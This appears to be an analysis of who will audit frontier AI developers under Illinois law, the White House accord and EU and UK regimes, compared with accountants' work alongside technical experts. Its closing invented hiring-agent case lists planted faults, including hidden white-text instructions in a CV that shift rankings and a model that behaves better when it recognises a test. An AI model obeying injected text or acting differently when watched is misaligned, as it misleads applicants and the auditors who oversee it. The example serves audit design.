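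Much of this work resembles an accountant's. The Act prescribes no tests, and the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor can therefore do a large part of the job by checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved each release.

The rule on misleading statements is much harder to check from records. If it had applied to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an auditor would have needed skills like METR's to judge whether the company's wording about its faster research was materially misleading. The auditor would also have needed some legal judgement, because the Act excuses statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

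### Whose vocabulary the Act uses

The wording of the audit rule comes from several occupations.

| Wording in the Act | Whose term it is | What the auditor must do or have |
|---|---|---|
| "generally accepted auditing standards" | Accountants | Follow these standards, together with "best practices" |
| "internal controls" | Accountants | Assess them in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority |
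| "lead auditor" | Certification bodies | Have one person sign the report to certify its results |
| "substantially complied" | Lawyers | Judge how serious any lapses were |
| "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models" | Model evaluators | Have experience of employing or contracting people with this expertise |

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers specifically to the standards for auditing a company's financial statements. That meaning would fit the Act badly, because those standards do not explain how to audit compliance with a safety law. Accountants examine compliance under separate attestation standards.

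A court could read the phrase more loosely. The US government publishes its own "generally accepted government auditing standards", and people without an accounting licence use them to audit how well public programmes perform. The addition of "best practices" also suggests that the Illinois General Assembly had more than accountants' rules in mind. But it did not define the phrase, so a cautious developer has reason to choose an auditor who satisfies both readings.

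The competence clause favours model evaluators less than it first appears to. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier-safety experts, but the lead auditor does not have to be one. The clause also does not explicitly require such experts to work on the audit itself, although a firm that left them out would struggle to show that it was competent to do the work. The audit report must list everyone involved, so a reader could at least see whether any experts took part.

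The law firm Latham & Watkins doubts that either financial auditors or safety researchers fully qualify yet, and says the researchers may also lack the institutional independence that the Act requires. It expects few qualified candidates in the short term and advises developers to start looking now. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

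### Why a hybrid firm is likely to win

Suppose an accounting firm and a non-profit group of model evaluators both want to audit the same developer. The accounting firm can examine internal controls, has procedures for documenting evidence and has written opinions on compliance before. It lacks frontier-safety experts, but the Act lets it hire them as contractors. If it starts using them on smaller jobs in 2027, it will have the required experience by 2028.

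The non-profit already employs the experts, but it would need to learn how to sample approvals, assess controls and write a compliance report, and could hire former auditors to help. That might be enough on the loose reading of "auditing standards". On the narrow reading, hiring a few accountants would not be enough, because American states generally allow only licensed accounting firms to issue reports under the profession's attestation standards, and accountants must usually own most of such a firm.

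An accounting firm can therefore buy what it lacks more easily than the evaluators can. In Abbott's terms, the Act makes it easy for accountants to subordinate evaluators, because one lead auditor signs and the experts can be contractors. Anthropic already works with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. The AICPA's service with AIUC puts an accountant in charge of an engagement that includes technical tests. Accounting firms also won much of the work under the EU's Digital Services Act.

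A shortage of experts could still prevent this outcome or improve the evaluators' terms. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so an accounting firm could not hire it as a subcontractor. Skilled evaluators can also work for AI companies, so they might refuse a contract that let an accountant rewrite their conclusions. OpenAI chose four research and evaluation organisations, and no accounting firm, for its voluntary programme of embedded assessments. But that programme did not require a report on compliance, which is where an accounting firm has the advantage.

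A hybrid led by accountants is therefore most likely to prevail in Illinois, though no one has yet carried out an audit under the Act. The quality of such an audit would depend heavily on whether the experts can put a finding in the report when the lead auditor disagrees, a question the Act leaves open.

### Independence and access in Illinois

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still chooses next year's auditor. An auditor that expects to earn $2 million a year for five years has $8 million in later fees at stake when it writes its first report, even if the first fee is fixed.

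The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest" either. Shares in the developer would clearly count. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract or the free use of models that Anthropic gave METR for its 2026 assessment would. The ban applies to the auditing organisation, whereas the Act only requires the report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest. Accountants' professional rules are stricter on some of these points, which gives accountants another advantage if a developer wants to avoid disputes about independence.

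The auditor has a right to see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for accountants and evaluators to keep the records they need. Accountants have to keep enough evidence for another experienced auditor to understand how they reached their conclusion, and evaluators need their raw results to check a surprising score. The Act also doesn't specify whether "materials" includes a working copy of the model, so an evaluator who wants to run new tests may have to negotiate for access.

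The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives a redacted version. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the developer does not get a compliant audit, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

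No public body will license these auditors or routinely inspect their work. If an auditor seems unqualified, the attorney general's remedy is to sue the developer for failing to obtain the required audit. A court may then have to define "demonstrated competence", years after audit firms have established themselves in the market.

### The White House accord

Six companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord sets out four layers of protection:

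1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

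Accountants will find the accord's structure familiar, because listed companies have long organised their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. But the accord's controls concern a model's alignment and its ability to help with weapons, and the word "evaluator" could include organisations such as METR.

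The accord also does not settle whether a control counts as working if staff follow it, as an accountant might conclude, or only if its tests catch dangerous models, as an evaluator would insist.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts, and independent reviews of their work.

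Schellman, an accounting firm, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from such rules. An evaluation non-profit would probably find formal accreditation more burdensome. Even so, the accord does lack the definitions that Desai says are missing. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system, and warns that expensive requirements could exclude smaller developers.

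Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Its text leaves open whether the government will later turn the steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

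The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have a board committee review compliance.

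This order is awkward for auditors, who normally need criteria before accepting an engagement. A company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so the board committee could also meet before they have found anything. Hiring early does let the auditor object to a vague standard while the company is still writing it, but an auditor who drafts the standard will later be reviewing their own work.

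The December statement mentions only an "auditor", not an "evaluator", which may be shorthand. It also describes the job as monitoring safety, which suggests continuous work with access to models, whereas accountants usually report on a past period. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's task force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies' financial reporting, so he would naturally use the language of auditors and board committees. The companies' choice of auditors will be better evidence than the wording of what they think the promise means.

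### Federal law as a substitute

A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal law or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, covering the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of incidents. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it gives so little detail about what the audits must contain.

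The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". The heading names the task but no occupation. "Verification" is also a less specialised word than "audit", and engineers, evaluators and accountants could all claim to do it.

The draft may never become law. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A federal law could also override the states' rules outright, which would make the Illinois test for an equivalent audit irrelevant.

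### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI, but it lets the seller of a tool that ranks job applicants assess the tool without an outside auditor. The seller prepares technical documents and declares that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The same applies to most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including education, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

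The main exception on the list is biometrics, such as software that identifies people from their faces. A provider can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. If AI is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, a notified body assesses the AI as part of that process.

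Unlike Illinois, the EU checks assessors before they start work. An organisation applies to a national authority to become a notified body. The authority examines its independence and competence, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The organisation must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI system, data and legal requirements. It may not design, sell or use the systems it assesses, or advise on them.

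The AI Act also addresses a problem that hybrid firms will face in Illinois. A notified body may hire subcontractors, but it remains responsible for their work and must have enough in-house expertise to judge it. An accounting firm that could not tell a good red team from a bad one would fail this requirement. If a provider's tests of a biometric system are unsatisfactory, the notified body must also go beyond reviewing documents and carry out adequate tests itself.

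These rules favour established product-testing organisations, such as the German TÜV companies and BSI. Bodies that already assess medical devices under EU law have a shorter route to AI work, because national authorities have already checked them against much of what the AI Act requires. A new organisation of model evaluators would first have to build an administrative system. Its staff might be better at finding unusual faults, but an authority can check procedures, contracts and insurance more easily than it can measure that ability.

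EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The date for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and biometrics, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also reduces immediate demand for assessors. An organisation that has already paid for specialists and accreditation may have to wait more than a year for the business it expected.

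### External evaluators for general-purpose models

Under separate EU rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code's safety chapter comes much closer than Illinois does to describing a model evaluator. It says external evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and technical experience of testing models, protect sensitive information and agree to keep commercial secrets. As evidence that an evaluation team is qualified, the code suggests a doctorate or recognised publications, a widely used evaluation method the team developed, or three years' work in a directly relevant field, among other examples.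 An accountant could qualify as part of a team with the right specialists, but an accounting licence would not count as evidence.

Developers do not need external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find anyone adequately qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

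The exception for a failed search has a sensible purpose, because hiring an unqualified evaluator to satisfy a rule could create false confidence. But the developer runs the search and judges the applicants, so it could set terms that serious evaluators would refuse, such as a very short test period, and then report that it had found nobody. A regulator would have to examine the terms of the offer to tell a real shortage from one the developer had created.

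Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Unlike a developer that chooses its own evaluators, the Commission has no financial stake in a favourable result. Its evaluators will probably examine only some models, so most routine testing will still depend on arrangements between developers and evaluators.

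### People, methods or firms

Illinois makes competence a criterion for auditors but doesn't specify how to establish it. The UK government's 2025 roadmap compared several ways to establish competence for AI assurance in general. A professional body could certify or register individuals, someone could certify their methods, or an accreditation body could approve their employers.

Suppose a hospital wants an outside team to check an AI system that summarises patients' records. If it asks for a registered individual, the assessor will have passed an examination and agreed to a code of conduct, but might still use a poor method. A certified method gives the hospital more confidence in the procedure, but an inexperienced assessor could apply it badly, and the method may become obsolete when the developer replaces the model. An accredited firm should have procedures for training, supervision and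 complaints, though it might send its most junior employee.

These choices also affect who gets the work. Professional bodies with experience of examining and disciplining members, such as those for accountants and engineers, are well placed to register individuals. Certifying methods would favour the people who invented them, probably data scientists and security testers. Accreditation suits large firms that can afford the administrative costs. UKAS already accredits certifiers of AI management systems, using the ISO/IEC 42006 standard, and CREST accredits firms that test AI security.

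The UK government preferred to start with a scheme for individuals, but thought the field was too immature for a full professional one. It gave the first steps to a consortium of existing organisations, which would start with a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also work on a skills framework and on the information that assessors need from companies. Separately, the government promised £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

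Starting with a code of ethics is quick, because people with different methods can agree not to conceal a conflict of interest, but it postpones the harder dispute over skills. If the framework required every assessor to know how to examine an organisation's controls, accountants would have an advantage. If it required programming, most accountants would need retraining. A framework with a common core and separate specialisms would exclude fewer people, but clients would have to know which specialist they needed.

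A voluntary code also has limited force, because a member expelled from a professional body for breaking it can keep selling AI audits unless clients or the law require membership. Britain has created demand for credible assessors but has not yet given any group the exclusive right to act as assessors.

### Who can get a credential

Several private organisations already sell or award credentials to individuals. Their entry requirements differ more than their titles suggest.

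| Credential | Entry requirement | Main route in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA | An approved audit or accounting qualification | IT auditors, internal auditors and accountants |
| AI Governance Professional, from the IAPP | None beyond the exam | Privacy staff, lawyers, compliance managers and anyone else who passes |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Open courses and an exam | Anyone willing to learn the organisation's audit schemes |
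| BABL AI's auditor certificate | Open, paid courses and assessment | Career changers and people already doing AI governance |

ISACA, an international association that grew out of IT auditing, offers an AI auditing credential for people who are already auditors. Candidates can qualify with ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or an approved alternative, such as an American accounting licence or the main certificate for internal auditors. The information systems certificate normally requires five years of relevant experience, although education and other work can replace up to three of those years. The AI exam has 90 multiple-choice questions about governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

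An accountant who has never tested a language model can therefore take the exam, while a METR researcher who has tested dozens must first get an audit qualification. ISACA has a reasonable argument for this. Auditors need to know how to gather evidence, document it and protect their independence, and a short AI course could not teach all that from scratch. But the rule also protects people who already hold audit qualifications from competition, much as CREST's rules do for penetration testers.

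The IAPP, originally an association of privacy professionals, sets no such condition, so anyone can take its exam. The 100 multiple-choice questions cover how AI works, the relevant laws, and how organisations should govern the development and use of AI. Somebody who passes should understand what an AI governance programme contains, but has not had to audit one.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, teaches its courses for free. It breaks an audit into detailed criteria that an organisation either meets or fails, which makes different auditors' results easier to compare. These criteria work well for checking that a company has appointed an ethics committee, but less well for judging whether the committee made a good decision. ForHumanity also separates advising a client from auditing it, a distinction on which New York's bias auditors disagreed.

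BABL AI carries out audits and trains auditors. Its courses cover machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. Its credential gives more prominence to bias testing and statistics than the other three do. A company that does audits knows what the work involves, but it also has an interest in teaching its own method as the standard.

An employer learns little about who is competent from an exam that almost anyone can pass. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates could carry out a sound AI audit. If an easy exam passes 18 of these 20 and 40 of the other 80, only 31% of its certificate holders are competent. If a difficult exam passes 14 of the 20 and 4 of the others, the share rises to 78%, but the exam turns away six people who could have done the work, which is a serious loss when so few qualified people are available.

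These figures also depend on what the exam tests. A multiple-choice exam can test whether someone knows that poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, but not whether they could elicit a model's best performance or would notice that it had cheated. None of the four credentials can replace evidence of practical skill in testing frontier models, and neither the Illinois law nor the accord requires any of them.

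A developer choosing an auditor for 2028 could test that skill directly by giving each bidder access to a model or a set of company records in which the developer's staff had planted ten faults. A team that normally finds 80% of such faults would find at least six of the ten 97% of the time, while a team that normally finds 30% would do so 5% of the time. The faults would have to resemble the ones that matter, and somebody other than the developer should choose them, because a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could use the test to find one.

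## What earlier contests between accountants and technical experts show

No one has yet audited an AI developer under the Illinois law, so there is no direct evidence of how accountants and model evaluators would share the work. But researchers have closely studied two cases in which accountants compete or work with technical experts in other fields. Accounting firms compete with engineering and certification firms to check companies' sustainability reports, which cover matters such as greenhouse gas emissions and working conditions. This case provides evidence about who wins new assurance work. In financial audits, accountants rely on valuation specialists to judge what hard-to-price assets are worth, which provides evidence about what happens to experts' findings when an accountant signs the report.

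### Who checks sustainability reports

Many companies bought these checks before any law required them. The number of S&P 500 companies with outside assurance rose sharply between 2010 and 2020, according to *ESG assurance in the United States* (Gipper, Ross and Shi, 2025).

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, tracks who provides assurance on companies' sustainability information. Its latest study covers about 1,400 large companies in 22 countries and territories. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) summarises the study and reports that 75% of the companies obtained assurance on at least some of this information in 2024, mostly limited assurance. The figure for 2019 was 51%, according to Press Portal's *More Global Companies Seek Assurance on Sustainability Reporting* (2025).

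Accounting firms' share of the engagements has changed little worldwide but has grown in the United States:

| Year | All places studied | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57% | Under half |
| 2022 | 58% | 23% |
| 2023 | 55% | 28% |
| 2024 | 59% | 32% |

The American figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Accounting Today's *More companies get assurance on sustainability reporting*. IFAC's American sample is only 100 companies, so a rise of four percentage points is only a few engagements. IFAC also has an interest in showing that accountants lead the market, although by its own figures non-accounting firms did about two-thirds of the American work. IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023) reports that those firms also had the larger share in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, South Africa and Hong Kong in 2021.

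Where a company publishes the information seems to affect who checks it. IFAC found that companies that put it in their annual reports and have it checked overwhelmingly use their financial auditor. The auditor already knows the company and reads the rest of the report, so a rival has to persuade the client to pay for a second firm.

### How accountants made the environment auditable

The sociologist of accounting Michael Power studied an earlier stage of this contest, when accountants began to claim a role in environmental audits. His main paper on it is *Expertise and the construction of relevance* (1997). Xu and Andrew draw on Power and others in *Competing for the leading role* to explain that accountants can present auditing as a set of good practices that apply in any context. Subject specialists then become people an auditor can call on for help. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA makes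 much the same argument about AI.

Power's book *The Audit Society*, from the same year, names three techniques that make auditing work. As Bebbington and Larrinaga recount in *The influence of Power's Audit Society in environmental and sustainability accounting*, auditors test samples, rely on other specialists, and examine systems and processes instead of outcomes. For example, an auditor might check that a factory has a procedure for measuring the waste water it discharges into a river, pick some days to see whether staff followed it, and ask a chemist about the measuring equipment, all without finding out whether fish in the river are dying.

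This approach makes a large, unfamiliar subject manageable and can catch a factory that invents its figures. But Power (1991), in *Auditing and Environmental Expertise*, warned that environmental audits based on accounting could narrow people's idea of what companies are accountable for. Bebbington and Larrinaga describe a later example. Fossil fuel companies published sustainability reports and answered questionnaires about climate change, but neither their accounts nor these reports addressed the possibility that much of their reserves might never be burned. An auditor could have confirmed every figure in those reports without raising that possibility.

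In interviews with practitioners by the researcher Brendan O'Dwyer, which Bebbington and Larrinaga also describe, assurers from outside accounting were more interested than accountants in companies' actual performance, wanted to work more closely with clients, and were more willing to give advice. That may produce more useful findings, but it also creates a self-review threat, because assurers may end up assessing the results of their own advice.

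### Who should lead the team in Australia

In 2008, Australia's government was planning a market in carbon emissions and needed auditors to check companies' emissions data. Its climate department proposed teams in which technical experts would support a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the opinion. Xu and Andrew found that the department preferred accountants as lead auditors, especially those from the four largest firms, because the data would affect the value of tradable permits.

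Engineers objected that measuring emissions was a technical matter. One wrote that he would not sign anything produced by "a lawyer, an accountant or a related audit paper shuffler". Environmental auditors accepted mixed teams but wanted a central role in them. The department eventually registered auditors in three categories, only two of which allowed them to lead a team. Accountants' habit of delegating technical work to subordinates caused further disputes. The department was still revising its rules in 2019.

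Xu and Andrew conclude that the scheme essentially failed to meet its original purpose. That is weak evidence against putting accountants in charge, because the planned carbon market never became law and the scheme's auditors lost much of the work they had registered to do. Engineers did most of the checking in the EU's carbon market, so accountants do not always end up in charge, even when money depends on the figures. Specialists who keep their independence at first may lose it later. One environmental auditor whom Xu and Andrew interviewed worked for a Big Four firm for a time because it had bought his employer.

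### A standard open to every profession

Financial regulators, including the Financial Stability Board and the international association of securities regulators, called for a global standard for sustainability assurance that any profession could use, according to IAASB and IESBA's *Global Baseline Standards Sustainability Assurance* (2025). The task went to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for financial audits. It published the standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024.

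According to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000* (2025), anyone with the necessary competence may use the standard if they follow the international ethics code for accountants and their firm applies the IAASB's quality management standard. An engineering firm can use other rules if they are at least as demanding.

These conditions protect readers, since an engineer who owns shares in a client has the same conflict of interest as an accountant who does. They are also easy for accounting firms to meet, because those firms already follow both sets of rules, while an engineering firm may have to change its procedures and train its staff. ISSA 5000 incorporates parts of ISAE 3000, the accountants' general standard for assurance. In Abbott's terms, this is close to an intellectual jurisdiction, in which one group controls the knowledge and lets others practise.

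The IAASB serves more than accountants' interests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a separate public oversight body certifies that each IAASB standard followed due process and responds to the public interest. One of the two groups that advise the IAASB on putting ISSA 5000 into practice includes practitioners who are not accountants. IFAC, the accountants' federation, was warier of newcomers and called regulators' treatment of non-accountants who use the standard "absolutely critical" for protecting investors (IFAC, 2024).

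### Different rules in different EU countries

The EU's sustainability reporting directive requires large companies to have their reports checked, but lets each member state decide whether providers other than auditors may check them. In a country that reserves the work for auditors, an engineering firm cannot do it even if the standard for the work is open to everyone.

By September 2025, 20 European countries had written the directive into national law. Accountancy Europe's *CSRD transposition tracker* (2025) lists Denmark, France, Greece and Lithuania as admitting independent providers. *Sustainability assurance landscape after the CSRD* (Sabbatucci, Guidi and Giuliani, 2026) lists the same four, but reports that Greece will admit them only from 2027. It adds that Romania, which is not on Accountancy Europe's list, may accept accredited certification bodies, and that draft laws in Germany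 and Spain would also admit independent providers. By either count, most countries allow only auditors to do the work.

The laws may partly reflect who was already doing the work. Hinks notes in *Warning on EU sustainability audits* that independent providers had only a small share of the European market in 2021. Reserving the work for auditors therefore disrupted few existing businesses there, whereas in Japan it would have taken work from the firms that did most of it. Panos Prodromides, who chairs the committee of Europe's audit regulators, told Hinks that independent providers could still come to dominate if people judged their work better. He wants them regulated as robustly as auditors are.

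The EU has since reduced the amount of assurance it will require. Under a compromise reached in December 2025, the reporting duty covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and the EU dropped its plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Sabbatucci and colleagues expect many companies outside the duty to go without assurance or choose a provider freely. They also expect firms to have less reason to train specialists.

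### Whether accountants do the work better

Researchers have compared accountants with other assurance providers many times, and which group does better depends partly on what they measure. Studies that Sabbatucci and colleagues review found that accountants' assurance reports conform better to the prescribed format. Other providers were better at including the information on environmental risk that readers need, and one study found that the largest accounting firms gave weaker recommendations and opinions.

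Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues (2025) used data from 32 countries in *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*. They measured quality by how often a company changed its metrics from the year before or restated earlier figures to correct errors. Clients of accounting firms did both more often.

Journal of Accountancy's *Sustainability assurance link to reporting quality* describes a study of 848 assured sustainability reports. Accounting firms had checked 63% of them. The companies later restated about 20% of their reports, some to correct errors and others because they had changed their scope or methods.

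A restatement can be good news, because somebody has to find an error before the company can correct it:

share of reports corrected = share with an error × chance that someone finds and corrects it.

A higher correction rate among accountants' clients could mean that accountants find more errors, or that their clients make more. For example, a company will correct 20% of its reports if 40% contain errors and it finds half of those, or if 25% contain errors and it finds four-fifths of those.

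The companies also chose their providers, which could explain the difference even if neither kind of provider is better. Suppose 100 careful companies correct an earlier error in 30% of their reports, whoever checks them, and 100 careless companies do so in 10%. If 80 of the careful companies and 40 of the careless ones hire accounting firms, the accountants' clients will correct errors in 23% of their reports and the other providers' clients in 15%. Bentley‐Goode and colleagues also examined what influences the choice of provider, which helps, but researchers can adjust only for differences they can observe.

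Tan's doctoral thesis looked at what companies did after the check. Among companies with a high environmental impact, those that used an accounting firm later had lower carbon emissions. Using an accounting firm was associated with fewer violations of environmental rules only among companies with a low impact. Emissions matter more to the public than restatements do, but lower emissions are harder to credit to the assurer, because a company that already plans to cut its emissions may choose a well-known firm to confirm the cuts.

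A different study design gives better evidence that assurance itself improves the accuracy of reported figures, whoever provides it. In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Gipper, Sequeira and Shi estimated what each company's emissions should be and measured how far its reported figures were from that estimate. Assurance was associated with more accurate figures, but only for the categories of emissions that the assurer had checked. If the only reason were that careful companies were more likely to buy assurance, their unchecked figures should have been more accurate too.

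*A CPA's role as a leading assurance provider*, published by the accountants' professional bodies AICPA & CIMA, claims that research suggests larger improvements when the assurer is a CPA. The studies give that claim some support, but they do not rule out other explanations and are mostly about the accuracy of reports.

### How auditors use valuation specialists

In financial audits, accountants and experts work on the same team. Many companies own assets with no market price, such as a subsidiary or a complicated loan, and have to estimate their fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay today. For a business expected to earn C next year, with earnings growing at a rate g, a simple estimate is

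value = C / (r − g),

where r is the yearly return a buyer would demand. If C is $10 million and g is 2%, the business is worth $167 million when r is 8% but only $143 million when r is 9%. No document in the company's files proves that one of these rates is right, so auditors often ask a valuation specialist.

The international standard on using an auditor's expert, ISA 620, makes the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor must consider whether the expert is competent and objective, learn enough about the field to set the task, and agree its scope with the expert. Once the expert has finished, the auditor judges whether the assumptions and methods are reasonable, the data are sound, and the findings fit the other evidence. An auditor who is not satisfied must ask the expert for more work or do more themselves. A clean audit report normally does not mention the expert.

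These rules make one person responsible to the reader, but the auditor must then judge work that they hired an expert to do. If the specialist prefers 9% and the company used 8%, the auditor, who knows less about valuation than the specialist, decides whether the $24 million gap matters.

### What happened to the specialists' findings

For *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2020), Griffith interviewed 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists about how they worked together. The auditors only partly accepted the specialists' expertise and competed with them for control, so they tended to make the specialists' work conform to their own views. Griffith concluded that auditors used specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

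A team that behaves this way can formally satisfy the standard by hiring a qualified expert and filing the expert's report. The audit is worse when the expert's doubts are correct but don't affect the conclusion. Interviews with 42 people cannot establish how often that happens, and people on each side of a rivalry may describe the other side unfairly.

Griffith's earlier doctoral research, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (2014), supports the interviews. It found that specialists' caveats improved auditors' judgements when the auditors considered the client less credible. Auditors who trusted the client discounted the caveats and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable.

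According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017), KPMG's in-house specialists documented information that contradicted the favourable picture in the accounts of the mortgage lender New Century. The audit partner ignored them and let New Century file its financial statements without fixing the problems. The company went bankrupt in 2007. KPMG already had the expertise on staff, so hiring more specialists would not have helped.

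Auditors can also keep formal control of work while losing real control of it. Smith-Lacroix, Durocher and Gendron (2012) interviewed Canadian accountants for *The erosion of jurisdiction* and argue that fair values make it harder for auditors to control their own expertise. In Abbott's terms, valuation specialists are subordinate to auditors, but auditors now depend on these specialists for judgements that auditors used to make themselves.

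### Where AI is similar

Like sustainability assurance, AI assurance has begun largely with voluntary purchases, in a subject that few accountants know well. The American market for sustainability assurance suggests that technical firms can hold most of such a market for years while clients are free to choose. A law can quickly close the market to them, as happened in the EU. Illinois leaves AI auditing open to technical firms, and because it requires a separate audit of AI safety, accountants there would benefit less from already auditing a company's annual report.

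The valuation cases are more relevant to the Illinois clause that lets an auditor use contractors as its frontier-safety experts. An accounting firm could hire excellent model evaluators and still discount their caveats, especially if it trusted the developer. Illinois requires the report to list the participants, but readers could not tell from that list if one of them had disagreed with the conclusion.

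Griffith's findings show the risk of auditors overruling experts, but they are less useful for understanding auditors who can't tell when an expert is wrong. The second problem is more likely with AI, because auditors have their own views about interest rates and growth but few have a view on how to test an AI model.

### Where AI is different

AI changes much faster than the subjects of these earlier audits. The IAASB issued its draft of ISSA 5000 in August 2023, and the final standard applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, more than three years later. That pace is tolerable for carbon accounting, because burning a litre of diesel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide every year. A standard that prescribed particular tests for AI models would probably be out of date before it took effect. A slow standard could still cover independence and record-keeping,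 which accountants know best, while evaluators kept updating the tests.

The possible harm is also different. A company that misreports its emissions can publish a corrected figure the next year, and researchers can treat the correction as a sign of quality. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, correcting the report would not undo the harm. Comparisons of average quality are a poor guide to this risk, because a provider that usually does slightly better work might still be worse at noticing the most serious danger. Researchers will also struggle to repeat the comparisons for frontier AI. One sustainability sample contained 848 assured reports, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord.

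Developers also control access more than polluters and borrowers do. Scientists can test a river downstream of a factory without the owner's permission, and a valuation specialist can compare an estimate with the prices of similar businesses. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and Illinois gives only the official auditor a right of access. An evaluator working as the auditor's contractor could lose access by falling out with the auditor, and so would be less free to object than a valuation specialist who can check the market independently.

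## Which division of the work would find the most safety problems

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and sends out rejections. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model, and employers in New York City use it. This example is invented, and so are its seven faults, which somebody has planted to see who would find them:

1. The company released 4 of the 25 model updates in a sample without approval.
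2. The agent selects 30% of men and 21% of women.
3. When an applicant hides instructions in a CV, in white letters on a white page, the ranking changes in 6 of 200 attempts.
4. If the model fails to respond, the agent records a score of zero and rejects the applicant instead of passing the CV to a person.
5. Employers never tell applicants about the software, although the city's law requires it.
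6. The agent's score rewards unbroken employment instead of ability to do the job.
7. The model follows its instructions more carefully when it recognises a test.

In the table, "directly" means a competent practitioner would look for the fault as part of their ordinary method. "By luck" means they might come across it while looking for something else. Each entry describes an occupation working alone.

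| Fault | Accountant | Safety engineer | Data scientist or model evaluator | Security tester | Lawyer | Social scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved updates | Directly | By luck | No | No | No | No |
| Unequal selection rates | No | No | Directly | No | By luck | By luck |
| Hidden text in a CV | No | By luck | By luck | Directly | No | No |
| No safe fallback | No | Directly | By luck | By luck | No | By luck |
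| Missing notice | By luck | No | No | No | Directly | By luck |
| Score rewards unbroken employment | No | No | By luck | No | By luck | Directly |
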